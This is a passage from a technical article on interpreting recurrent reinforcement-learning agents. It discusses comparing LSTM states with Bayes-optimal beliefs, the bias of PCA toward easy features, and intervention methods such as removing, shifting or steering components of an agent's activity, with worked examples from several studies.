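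The optimal agent therefore has to remember four counts, the wins and losses on each arm, but not the order in which they occurred. Each pull has four possible outcomes, so 20 pulls can produce about 1.1 trillion different histories but only 1,771 different sets of counts. The counts are a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant.

### Comparing an LSTM with the optimal agent

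*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports on LSTM agents trained on four two-armed bandits and LSTM networks trained on ten prediction tasks. Two of the bandits gave win-or-lose rewards and two gave continuous ones. The payout probabilities change from episode to episode, so the trained weights cannot contain them, and the agent has to learn them within each episode through its recurrent activity. Researchers call this meta-learning. After training, the bandit agents earned almost exactly as much as the optimal agent.

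The bandit agents had 256 LSTM units. To avoid choosing between the cell state and the hidden state, the researchers joined them into one list of 512 numbers and ran PCA on it. Plotted on the first two components, the LSTM's states looked similar to the optimal agent's states plotted in the same way. The researchers then tested the resemblance with a method from theoretical computer science.

The method treats each agent as a machine with a state s. Write g for the rule that updates the state after an input x, f for the rule that gives the output, and φ for a map that translates states of machine N into states of machine M. Machine M simulates machine N if

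```
φ(g_N(s, x)) = g_M(φ(s), x)
f_N(s, x)    = f_M(φ(s), x)
```

for every state and input that can occur. The upper line requires that updating and then translating gives the same state as translating and then updating. The lower line requires the same output. If each machine simulates the other, their computations are equivalent.

A trained network can meet these conditions only approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely it did. They gave the trained LSTM and the optimal agent the same sequences of actions and rewards, taken from the LSTM's episodes. They kept as many principal components of the LSTM's state as there are numbers the optimal agent must remember (four for the win-or-lose bandits) and rescaled them to equal variance. They then used 500 episodes to train one small network to translate LSTM states into optimal states and another to do the reverse, and measured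 the errors on 500 other episodes.

They also replaced the real states with the translated ones and compared the rewards the resulting actions would earn. To put an optimal state into the LSTM, they set the four components to their translated values and the other 508 to their averages.

In almost every task, the states translated from the LSTM to the optimal agent were close to the true ones, and the optimal agent's outputs from them closely matched the LSTM's. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, and the LSTM's outputs from the translated states sometimes differed noticeably from the optimal ones.

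### Why the map has to work in both directions

Similar plots are weak evidence of similar computation. Both agents received the same inputs, so any memory of those inputs would tend to change at the same moments, and a plot of two components leaves out two of the four dimensions of the optimal state. A successful map from the LSTM to the counts is better evidence, but it shows only that the counts can be decoded from the LSTM's state. A network that stored every pull in order would also pass this test, because the full history determines the counts.

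The reverse map, from the counts to the state, detects such a network. Suppose that after two pulls of one arm, the network's state is 2 for a win followed by a loss, and 0 for a loss followed by a win. Both histories contain one win and one loss, so a map from the state to the counts makes no error. But the reverse map has to return the same value for both histories. The best value is 1, which is off by 1 each time. The reverse error therefore measures how much the network separates histories that the optimal agent treats alike.

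State comparisons can easily mislead. In the bandit tasks, the state errors were often about as low before training as after it. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect: a large random recurrent network tends to give every history its own state, and a flexible map can recover the counts from those states. They still found that the untrained agents did not resemble the optimal agent computationally. In these tasks, that difference must mainly reflect the agents' outputs, which would differ from the optimal ones however the agents stored the past, because untrained agents have not learned to choose.

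A stricter control would keep a random LSTM frozen and train only the layers around it, as Deverett and colleagues did with one of their timing agents. If such an agent played the bandit well, its outputs would no longer distinguish it from a fully trained agent. The reverse map could then show whether training the recurrent weights brings the memory closer to the counts.

Explained variance did not indicate learning. In the win-or-lose bandit with equally likely payout probabilities, the four components explained 97% of the variance before training and 96% after it. Training lowered this share in 10 of the 14 tasks.

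Mikulik and colleagues think the reverse translation falls short because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. A network that predicts coin tosses could treat heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. The substitution may also be a cause, because it sets 508 components to their averages. If the LSTM's output depends on any of them, its choices will change even when the four translated scores are exactly right. A researcher could test this by keeping the LSTM's own scores on the four components and setting only the rest to their averages. If the reward then fell by as much as in the original test, the discarded 4% of the variance would be responsible.

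### Beliefs in other tasks

In most tasks, counts are not enough and the optimal agent needs a belief, meaning the probability of each possible state of the task given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the earlier states s, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

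In the Tiger problem, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's side correctly 80% of the time. A report of "left" raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. Opening the right-hand door would lose 12 points on average after one such report, but gain about 3.5 after two. If the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.74 before the second report of "left", which then raises it only to 0.92.

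Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained agents with five kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, and estimated the mutual information between their hidden states and such beliefs. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it can detect a relation of any shape. During training, the mutual information rose for variables that matter for choosing well and fell for irrelevant ones. The rise could occur simply because a network stores more of its history, since the full history contains all the available information about the belief. The fall is harder to explain that way, because a network that kept everything would not lose information selectively.

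Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, relied on behaviour instead. In their bandit, one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. They compared an ordinary LSTM agent with one whose memory they erased after every pull. From the second pull onward, they told this second agent which arm gave rewards. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, and the researchers concluded that the ordinary agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it is in. But any successful agent would average 9.5, whatever else its memory contained, because that is the best possible score. The first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average, and the other nine earn 1 each.

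### Training an agent to predict

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the two-way map to a wider range of tasks. Besides the win-or-lose bandit, they used bandits whose payout probabilities switch during the episode, the Tiger problem with a fixed or a moving tiger, and a task in which a cart must find out which of two hidden goals is correct. They also designed an "oracle" bandit with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5.

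The agents had a recurrent layer of 256 tanh units, without the gates of an LSTM, followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units that fed the policy. In one version, the whole network learned from reward. In the other, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and the policy learned from reward without changing those layers.

The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, of the map from optimal beliefs to each layer's activity after training. Low values mean the layer contains little beyond the belief.

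| Task | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, with prediction | Bottleneck, reward only | Bottleneck, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose bandit | 11.4 | 21.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Switching bandit (identical arms) | 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Fixed tiger, 80% accuracy | 25.0 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 35.4 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Oracle bandit | 53.7 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 2.3 |
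| Cart with hidden goal | 36.0 | 32.8 | 30.5 | 13.2 |

The recurrent layer matched the optimal belief poorly with or without prediction. In the harder moving-tiger task, the map from the reward-only agent's recurrent layer to the belief had an error of 0.03 on the same scale, compared with 35.4 for the reverse map. The layer therefore contained the belief along with much else. Errors for different layers are only roughly comparable unless the layers' activities are on the same scale, so differences between agents within one layer are more reliable.

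Prediction consistently improved the bottleneck layer. The layer's small size cannot explain this, because the reward-only agents had a bottleneck of the same size. Kuo and colleagues found no further improvement when reward also trained the predictive layers. In most tasks, the match got worse when they removed a term that discourages large changes in the belief from one step to the next.

Both versions earned close to the optimal reward in most tasks, even though their memories were not equally compact. Their performance differed in the hardest tasks, such as the oracle bandit, where the reward-only agent learned to pull the informative arm but did not consistently use the information it gave. The predictive agent also coped better when the task changed. After training on the moving tiger with 70% accurate listening, it averaged -15.9 points when tested at 80%, compared with -25.6 for the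 reward-only agent.

Some principal components of a successful agent's recurrent layer will probably reflect history that an optimal agent would forget. Even if these components match the optimal belief poorly, the agent may still hold that belief, because it may appear in compact form only in a later layer.

### An easy feature and a hard feature

In the bandit and Tiger tasks, the researchers knew what an optimal agent has to remember but could not control what the network stored. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) had more control in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, because they chose the variables, or features, that their networks had to compute.

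One of their networks received a list of binary inputs and computed two features, each as a separate output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even for inputs it was not trained on, and both outputs came from the same last hidden layer of 64 units.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%. Each figure is the R² of a regression that predicts the whole layer's activity from the feature.

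For a feature with two equally common values, R² is proportional to the squared distance between the average activities for those values. A tenfold difference in variance therefore puts the two averages about 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. Larger output weights for the hard feature can compensate, so that the network outputs both features equally well.

In a plot of the first two principal components, the activity formed two clusters that corresponded exactly to the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect in that plot because it appeared on the third component. An analyst who looked only at the first two would conclude that the network did something very simple. Keeping only those two components left the easy output perfect but reduced the hard output to chance accuracy. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four easy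 features, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively.

Single units also showed the bias. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. Labeling each unit by the feature that explains most of its variance would therefore also miss the hard feature.

The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. A component that grows during training may therefore track a feature the network had already learned.

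### Why the easy feature takes more of the variance

Part of the reason is that networks usually learn simple features early, and features learned early take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

The other reason is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden units are enough to compute it, and they can do so in at least two ways:

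| Inputs X, Y | XOR | Units for "at least one on" and "not both on" | Units for "only X on" and "only Y on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The activity of the "at least one" and "not both" units is the same whether only X or only Y is on. The activity of the "only X" and "only Y" units differs between those two cases, but it is the same whether both inputs are off or both are on. Each pair of units loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no map can turn either pair's activity exactly into the other's.

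The same table shows how PCA can rank such a feature too low. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, each unit in either version has a variance of 3/16, and the covariance between the units is -1/16. The first component is the difference between the units, which explains 67% of the variance, and the second is their sum, which explains 33%. XOR, the only thing these units compute, depends only on the sum and is uncorrelated with the first component.

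To allow for such alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all possible patterns of the hard feature's inputs explained together, which covers any function of those inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared, and sometimes reversed slightly, when the network had learned the hard feature first. The bias therefore seems to come from both causes.

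An analyst can use the same approach on an agent. If a variable depends on a combination of two past events, regressing the activity on the variable alone may find very little. Including every combination of the two events gives the analysis a better chance of finding the steps the network uses to compute the variable. However, the analyst must know which events matter, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of events.

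### Other influences on variance

Lampinen and colleagues also found that features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier. Some of the difference also arises because a feature present with probability p has a variance of p(1 - p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both shifted the activity by the same amount, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance. Important events in an agent's episode also explain less variance if they are infrequent.

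In transformers that had to report eight features one after another, features that came earlier in the sequence tended to explain more variance just before the output. The number of possible values also had an effect. In networks that answered questions about sentences, the identity of a noun, which has many possible values, explained far more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

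The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. It was slightly weaker in networks with tanh units and stronger in deeper networks. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, reversed it in some fully trained networks, depending on the optimiser. Some image networks, known as ResNets, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. When the researchers added other objects to the images, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming the hardest variable always has the least variance.

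### What this means for recurrent agents

These networks were feedforward networks, transformers and image networks trained on labelled examples in artificial tasks, not recurrent reinforcement-learning agents. The researchers also made the features statistically independent and required a separate output for each, whereas an agent's variables are usually correlated and contribute to the same choice. The figures of 50% and 5% are therefore a reason to check an agent's smaller components, but they don't measure how often its leading components omit something important.

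In the bandit task, the LSTM's four leading components contained enough information to recover the counts. But a count of wins is a sum over past inputs, which is about the easiest kind of variable for a recurrent layer to keep. This result does not show that PCA would find a variable that depends on past events in a more complicated way.

The bias also affects comparisons between agents. In one test by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained only on hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with some of the same inputs. Separately trained agents may therefore have similar leading components because they track the same simple variables, even if they make decisions differently. Agents that make decisions in the same way may also look different if they represent a nonlinear variable differently.

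Lampinen and colleagues still defend the analysis of representations. The easy feature does dominate the activity, and it determines one of the network's two outputs, so PCA correctly identified something important. But it would be wrong to infer that nothing else matters. Giving every component equal weight would not solve the problem, because the two outputs depend on at most two directions in the 64-dimensional layer, so most of the components would be irrelevant to behaviour.

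Their remedy is to start from a full description of the behaviour. An analyst who knows that a network outputs two features will notice if the leading components account for only one, and will keep looking. For an agent, this means listing the situations in which its choices differ and checking whether the components predict each difference. Intervening only on the leading components could confirm that they affect behaviour, but it would leave the other components untested and so would not reveal the omission.

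Researchers could measure the bias directly in a recurrent agent. For instance, the agent could see a series of coloured lights and then report, for equal rewards, whether the first light was red and whether the number of red lights was odd. Once it answered both questions perfectly, the researchers could measure how much of the recurrent layer's variance each answer explains and which components carry that variance. Repeating this with several agents and other pairs of easy and hard questions would show how often the leading components miss a variable that the agent needs.

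## Interventions on the agent's activity

Researchers test whether an agent uses a component by changing the component's score and observing what the agent does. This is easy because a program can overwrite the agent's recurrent activity between steps. It is harder to show that the component itself was responsible for a change in behavior, since any large disturbance may change what the agent does.

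### Removing, shifting and transplanting a score

Let h be the activity at one step, m the mean activity from the original centring, and v the component's loadings, scaled to length 1. The score is s = vᵀ(h - m). A researcher can change it in three ways:

```
remove        h′ = h - v vᵀ(h - m)
shift         h′ = h + αv
transplant    h′ = h + v (s_other - s)
```

Removal sets a component's score to 0, its average. A shift adds α to the score, and a transplant replaces it with the score s_other from another episode. The components are perpendicular, so the other scores stay the same. To remove several components at once, the researcher puts their loadings in the columns of a matrix V and subtracts V Vᵀ(h - m) from h.

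Centring the activity h before projecting it onto v matters because subtracting v vᵀh would also remove the average activity along v. If the projection vᵀh averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, this would set it to 0, five standard deviations from its mean. If the analyst standardised the units before PCA, the researcher has to standardise the activity, remove the component and then convert back to the original scale.

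It is best to run each episode twice from the same state with the same random numbers, once with the intervention and once without, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the intervention.

Shifting the score on a component allows a more exact prediction than removing the component. In the idealised version of the counter that Deverett and colleagues found, the score after the Set cue is a(T - u), and the agent acts when the score reaches zero. If the agent uses the counter, adding 10a to the score should delay the action by 10 frames, and subtracting 10a should make it 10 frames earlier. General damage to the network might also disrupt the timing, but probably not in proportion to the shift.

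An agent may use a component even if removing it has no effect, because two components can carry the same information. If the policy can work with either one, the researcher would have to remove both to see an effect.

### Matched controls

The usual control repeats the intervention along random directions, but removing a random direction barely changes the activity. Suppose a layer of 256 units has a total variance of 20, and the component of interest has a standard deviation of 3. A random direction has an average variance of 20/256, or a standard deviation of about 0.28. Removing it therefore changes the activity by about a tenth as much as removing the component.

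A fairer control makes a change of the same size along a random direction r of length 1:

h′ = h - r s,

where s is still the component's score at that step. However, a typical change of 3 is more than ten standard deviations along r, so this control takes the activity farther from its normal range than the removal does. If removing the component still affects behaviour more, the evidence is strong. If the control has just as large an effect, unfamiliar activity may be the cause in both cases. Removing another component with similar variance helps to separate these possibilities.

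### Hidden state and cell state

In an LSTM, a change to the hidden state alone may last only one step. Suppose a unit's cell state is 2 and its forget and output gates are close to 1, so its hidden state is about 0.96. If a researcher sets the hidden state to 0, the policy receives 0 at that step. At the next step, the LSTM calculates a new hidden state from the cell state, which is still about 2, so the hidden state returns to about 0.96. The change can last longer only through the recurrent weights, which feed the altered hidden state into the next step's gates and candidate cell state.

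Changing a principal component of the hidden state for one step tests its direct effect on the current action, but is a poor test of memory. Repeating the change at every step keeps the component from reaching the policy, although the cell state may still store the same information.

To change the memory, the researcher can edit the cell state and recalculate the hidden state from it. If the component comes from PCA on the hidden state, the cell state that produces the desired hidden state h′ is

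c′ = artanh(h′ / o),

where o is the output gate. This works only if h′ is smaller in magnitude than o in every unit. Close to that limit, tiny changes in the hidden state require large changes in the cell state. With the output gate at 1, raising a hidden value from 0.96 to 0.999 means raising the cell value from about 1.9 to 3.8.

The problem does not arise in plain recurrent layers or GRUs, which have no separate cell state.

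### Read-out weights

The policy computes a number for each action, here called the action score, before setting the action's probability. A component's read-out weight is the change in the action score when the component's score rises by 1. This is the factor wᵀv from the calculation for the four-step rhythm.

Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 3 and a read-out weight of 0.05, so a typical change in it moves the action score by 0.15. Another has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a read-out weight of 4, so a typical change moves the score by 1.2. The second component has a hundredth of the variance but eight times the effect. If the agent is choosing between two equally likely actions, a change of 0.15 raises the probability of one from 50% to 54%, while a change of 1.2 raises it to 77%. The second component's large read-out weight compensates for its small activity, as with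 the hard feature that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

If the policy has several layers, the gradient of the action score with respect to the activity replaces w, but it is accurate only for small changes in the activity.

Indirect effects at later steps can be larger than the direct effect. Suppose that raising the large component's score by 3 raises the small component's score by 0.15 at the next step. This moves the action score by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, four times the large component's direct effect. To measure such effects, the researcher has to let the network keep running after the change.

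### Loops in mazes and games

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* combines principal component plots with interventions in agents that repeat a task. Its maze agents have a GRU and see only the 3 × 3 area around them on a 10 × 10 grid. When an agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its recurrent state, so it can use what it has learned about the maze. The researchers also trained agents on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, using plain recurrent layers, GRUs and a newer recurrent design called Mamba.

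Once an agent had settled into a routine, its activity traced a closed loop in the leading principal components about once per episode. The researchers found such loops in the mazes and in eight Procgen games. Because smooth activity alone can produce a loop in a component plot, they also checked the full recurrent state. It returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point after one circuit, so the projection did not create the loop.

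The environment could still be causing the activity to repeat. An agent that repeats its route receives the same observations in every episode, and if the recurrent layer's starting state has less and less effect over time, the layer's activity will then repeat too. If each step shrinks the difference between two states by at least 10%, at most about 12% of it remains after a 20-step episode, and less than 0.003% after five episodes.

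The researchers started a trained GRU from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it the same sequence of recorded observations. The GRU settled into many different loops, whereas a layer that forgot its starting state would always end up in the same one. Most of the loops produced actions that would not have led to the recorded observations, and only a few tight clusters produced actions that would have. The loop therefore depends on the GRU's memory as well as its current input.

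In another test, the researchers added random noise to the recurrent state. In the mazes and most of the games, the activity soon returned to its loop. It took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or fish keep changing what the agent sees.

The researchers measured this stability by following pairs of runs that started slightly apart and averaging the natural logarithm of the factor by which their separation changed at each step. An average of -0.01 over 1,000 steps would mean that the separation shrank by a factor of about 22,000. The averages were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights. This contrast depends partly on how the researchers drew the random weights, since disturbances also die out in a random network with small enough weights.

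Recovery shows that the activity is stable but not that the agent uses the loop. It also makes removal experiments harder to interpret, because if the network corrects a one-step change within a few steps, behaviour may stay the same even though the component matters.

### Injecting a practised state

The injection experiment described earlier tested more directly whether agents use their recurrent activity, but only in the maze agents with a GRU. The researchers injected the practised state at the start of a new run, either whole or with some directions randomised. In the table, the "top correlated directions" are those that correlated most strongly with behaviour.

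| Recurrent state at the start | Typical steps to settle on the best route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary starting state | About 250 |
| Full state from a practised run | About 50 |
| Top correlated directions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 |
| Top correlated directions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 |

A control that kept an equal number of randomly chosen directions would further strengthen the evidence that the agent uses the top directions.

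Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method that produced these directions, does not maximise variance as PCA does. It looks for a direction u in the activity and a direction q in a second dataset, here a description of behaviour, that maximise the correlation

ρ = uᵀC_xy q / √(uᵀC_xx u × qᵀC_yy q).

C_xx and C_yy are the covariance matrices of the activity and the behaviour, and C_xy contains the covariances between them. The denominator cancels the effect of variance. Suppose one direction in the activity has a variance of 9 and is unrelated to the agent's route, while another has a variance of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.9 with the route. PCA ranks the first direction higher, whereas CCA ranks the second higher.

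For the behavioural data, the researchers turned each route into an image brightest along the path, then paired it with the average activity over the matching loop. In trained agents, the first ten correlations were all above 0.7. In a control using random states that would produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three.

The experiment also used PCA on the activity before CCA, with the retained components rescaled to equal variance, so the directions tested are mixtures of principal components. The results suggest that the retained components together contained what the agent needed, but they don't show what any single component contributed. Repeating the injection with only the first component, then the first two, and so on would show how many the agent needs to find its route in 50 steps.

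### Redirecting a world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will change. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained one to predict the motion of two discs that can collide. They point out that an analyst may be able to decode a quantity from the recurrent state even if the model's later predictions don't depend on it. To test for this dependence, they changed the state once, as if one disc had a different velocity, and let the model run for 12 steps without further input. They counted the change as successful only if the model correctly predicted the motion that would follow from the new velocity.

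To find useful directions, the researchers recorded 1,024 pairs of states that differed only because one disc's velocity had been changed. They then applied singular value decomposition to the differences, which amounts to PCA without centring. The resulting directions reflect only the effect of the velocity change, whereas the leading components of an ordinary recording reflect everything that varies. Researchers studying an agent could do the same by recording pairs of episodes that differ in a single reward.

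Changes along four directions in the model's 192-dimensional recurrent state were enough to redirect its predictions, but changes along two were not. The procedure also met the researchers' criteria in two of three newly trained networks. As controls, the researchers made no change, made random changes of equal size, and applied changes meant for the other disc or for another time. None of these controls reproduced the effect.

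Changes to a disc's position failed the same kind of control. Position is decodable from the recurrent state, since the model's output layer reads it from there, but the researchers did not find a way of editing it that specifically redirected the model. A better editing method might still succeed.

In a second study, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the velocity change after it entered the network. One step later, only 1% to 14% of its squared size remained along the original four directions. Most of the change had moved to other directions, which the researchers predicted with

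δ_k ≈ J_(k-1) ⋯ J_1 J_0 δ_0.

Here δ_0 is the original change, δ_k is the change after k steps, and each J is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each number of the current state affects each number of the next state. When carried forward this way, the four directions accounted for 87% to 97% of the squared size after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve.

When the researchers restarted the model with the moved change, which they calculated from the Jacobians, the predictions kept between 74% and 103% of their original improvement, depending on the network and on whether the discs collided. With an LSTM, they kept 89% to 99%. The researchers changed and tracked both the LSTM's hidden state and its cell state, although only the hidden state fed its output.

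A principal component is a fixed direction, so it can stop carrying a variable that the network still stores. Removing a component at step 40 may not remove the information it carried at step 20. A safer test changes the activity once, when the component is known to carry the variable, and measures the effect on the agent's later behaviour.

Chen and Liu also calculated how a small change in each of the 192 numbers would affect the model's output over the next eight steps, then used singular value decomposition to rank directions by their influence on that output. For changes a tenth the size of the original one, the calculation ranked the effects of different directions almost perfectly. At full size, a linear prediction missed the actual effect by 19% to 116%, so the effect of a small shift is a poor guide to that of a large one. With an agent, a researcher could use future action scores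 as the output.

### Pushing the switch earlier or later

Kim, Chow and Averbeck, in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, studied 40 recurrent networks that chose repeatedly between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped once near the middle of each block of trials. The networks learned through supervised training to copy choices based on a Bayesian observer, so they are not reinforcement-learning agents.

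The researchers used targeted dimensionality reduction to find the direction that tracked the probability that the swap had already happened. Activity along this direction generally rose after an unrewarded choice and fell after a rewarded one. Shortly before a choice, they gave the networks an extra input along this direction, against it, or in a random direction.

Input against the direction made the networks switch options later, and input along it in the trials before the usual switch made them switch earlier. Both effects grew with the strength of the input and were larger than those of random input. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction affects the choice, because general damage would probably not both delay and speed up the switch.

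One of the study's reviewers objected that the network may not compute the probability along this direction. The reviewer thought the researchers should have derived the direction from the network's update rule, for example from the Jacobian, instead of from the variance of the activity. Kim and colleagues accepted that their method may be limited in this way and left other methods to future work.

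The perturbations do not settle this objection. Suppose the network computes with a unit vector u, but the researcher pushes the activity along a different unit vector v. A push of size α along v also moves the activity by α vᵀu along u. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, vᵀu is 0.5, so half of the push acts along u. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically overlaps with u by about 0.06. Pushing along v would therefore have about eight times the effect of a random push, even though v is the wrong direction.

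If the Jacobian gives a candidate for u, the researcher can push only along the part of v that is perpendicular to u, v - (vᵀu)u. If this has no effect, the original push probably worked through u. The objection applies more strongly to principal components, because PCA does not use the task variable.

### Activity outside its normal range

An intervention can produce a combination of scores that never occurs in normal operation, even when each score is within its usual range. Suppose an agent's activity moves around a circle of radius 1 in the first two components. At the point (1, 0), removing the first component moves the activity to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which the activity never normally reaches. Transplanting the first score from (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Transplanting both scores together keeps the activity on the circle.

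Each unit in an LSTM's hidden state must also stay between -1 and 1. If a unit is at 0.95 and has a loading of 0.2 on a component, increasing that component by 1 would move the unit to 1.15, which the LSTM cannot produce.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the size of a change to an agent's activity matters. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. Each of its three LSTM layers has a cell state arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict whether the agent would later step onto a square or push a box off it, and in which direction. They then added a decoder's weight vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the cell state at selected squares.

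The interventions were meant to make the agent choose the long route in levels that also had a short one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and solved the level, so one that merely stopped the agent from playing well would fail. The table gives the success rates at α = 1.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: decoder vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: decoder vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
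|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Success rates with random vectors of similar size varied widely. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 33 to 38 percentage points, so a comparison with only one or two random directions could easily mislead.

Success fell when the intervention strength α was too small or too large. Bush and colleagues explain that a weak change hardly alters what the agent represents, while a strong one takes its activity outside the normal range. Changing more squares along the long route raised success at low strengths but lowered it at high ones, which fits this explanation.

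A researcher who tests a principal component should therefore try several intervention strengths, measured in standard deviations of the component's score. An effect at one standard deviation is much better evidence that the agent normally uses the component than an effect that appears only at ten. Low-variance components need particular care because even a small shift can be many standard deviations. In the read-out example, a shift of 3 is one standard deviation for the large component but ten for the small one.

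Bush and colleagues also used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. Without extra time to compute before its first move, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. Adding the decoder vectors for a better plan let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce this result.
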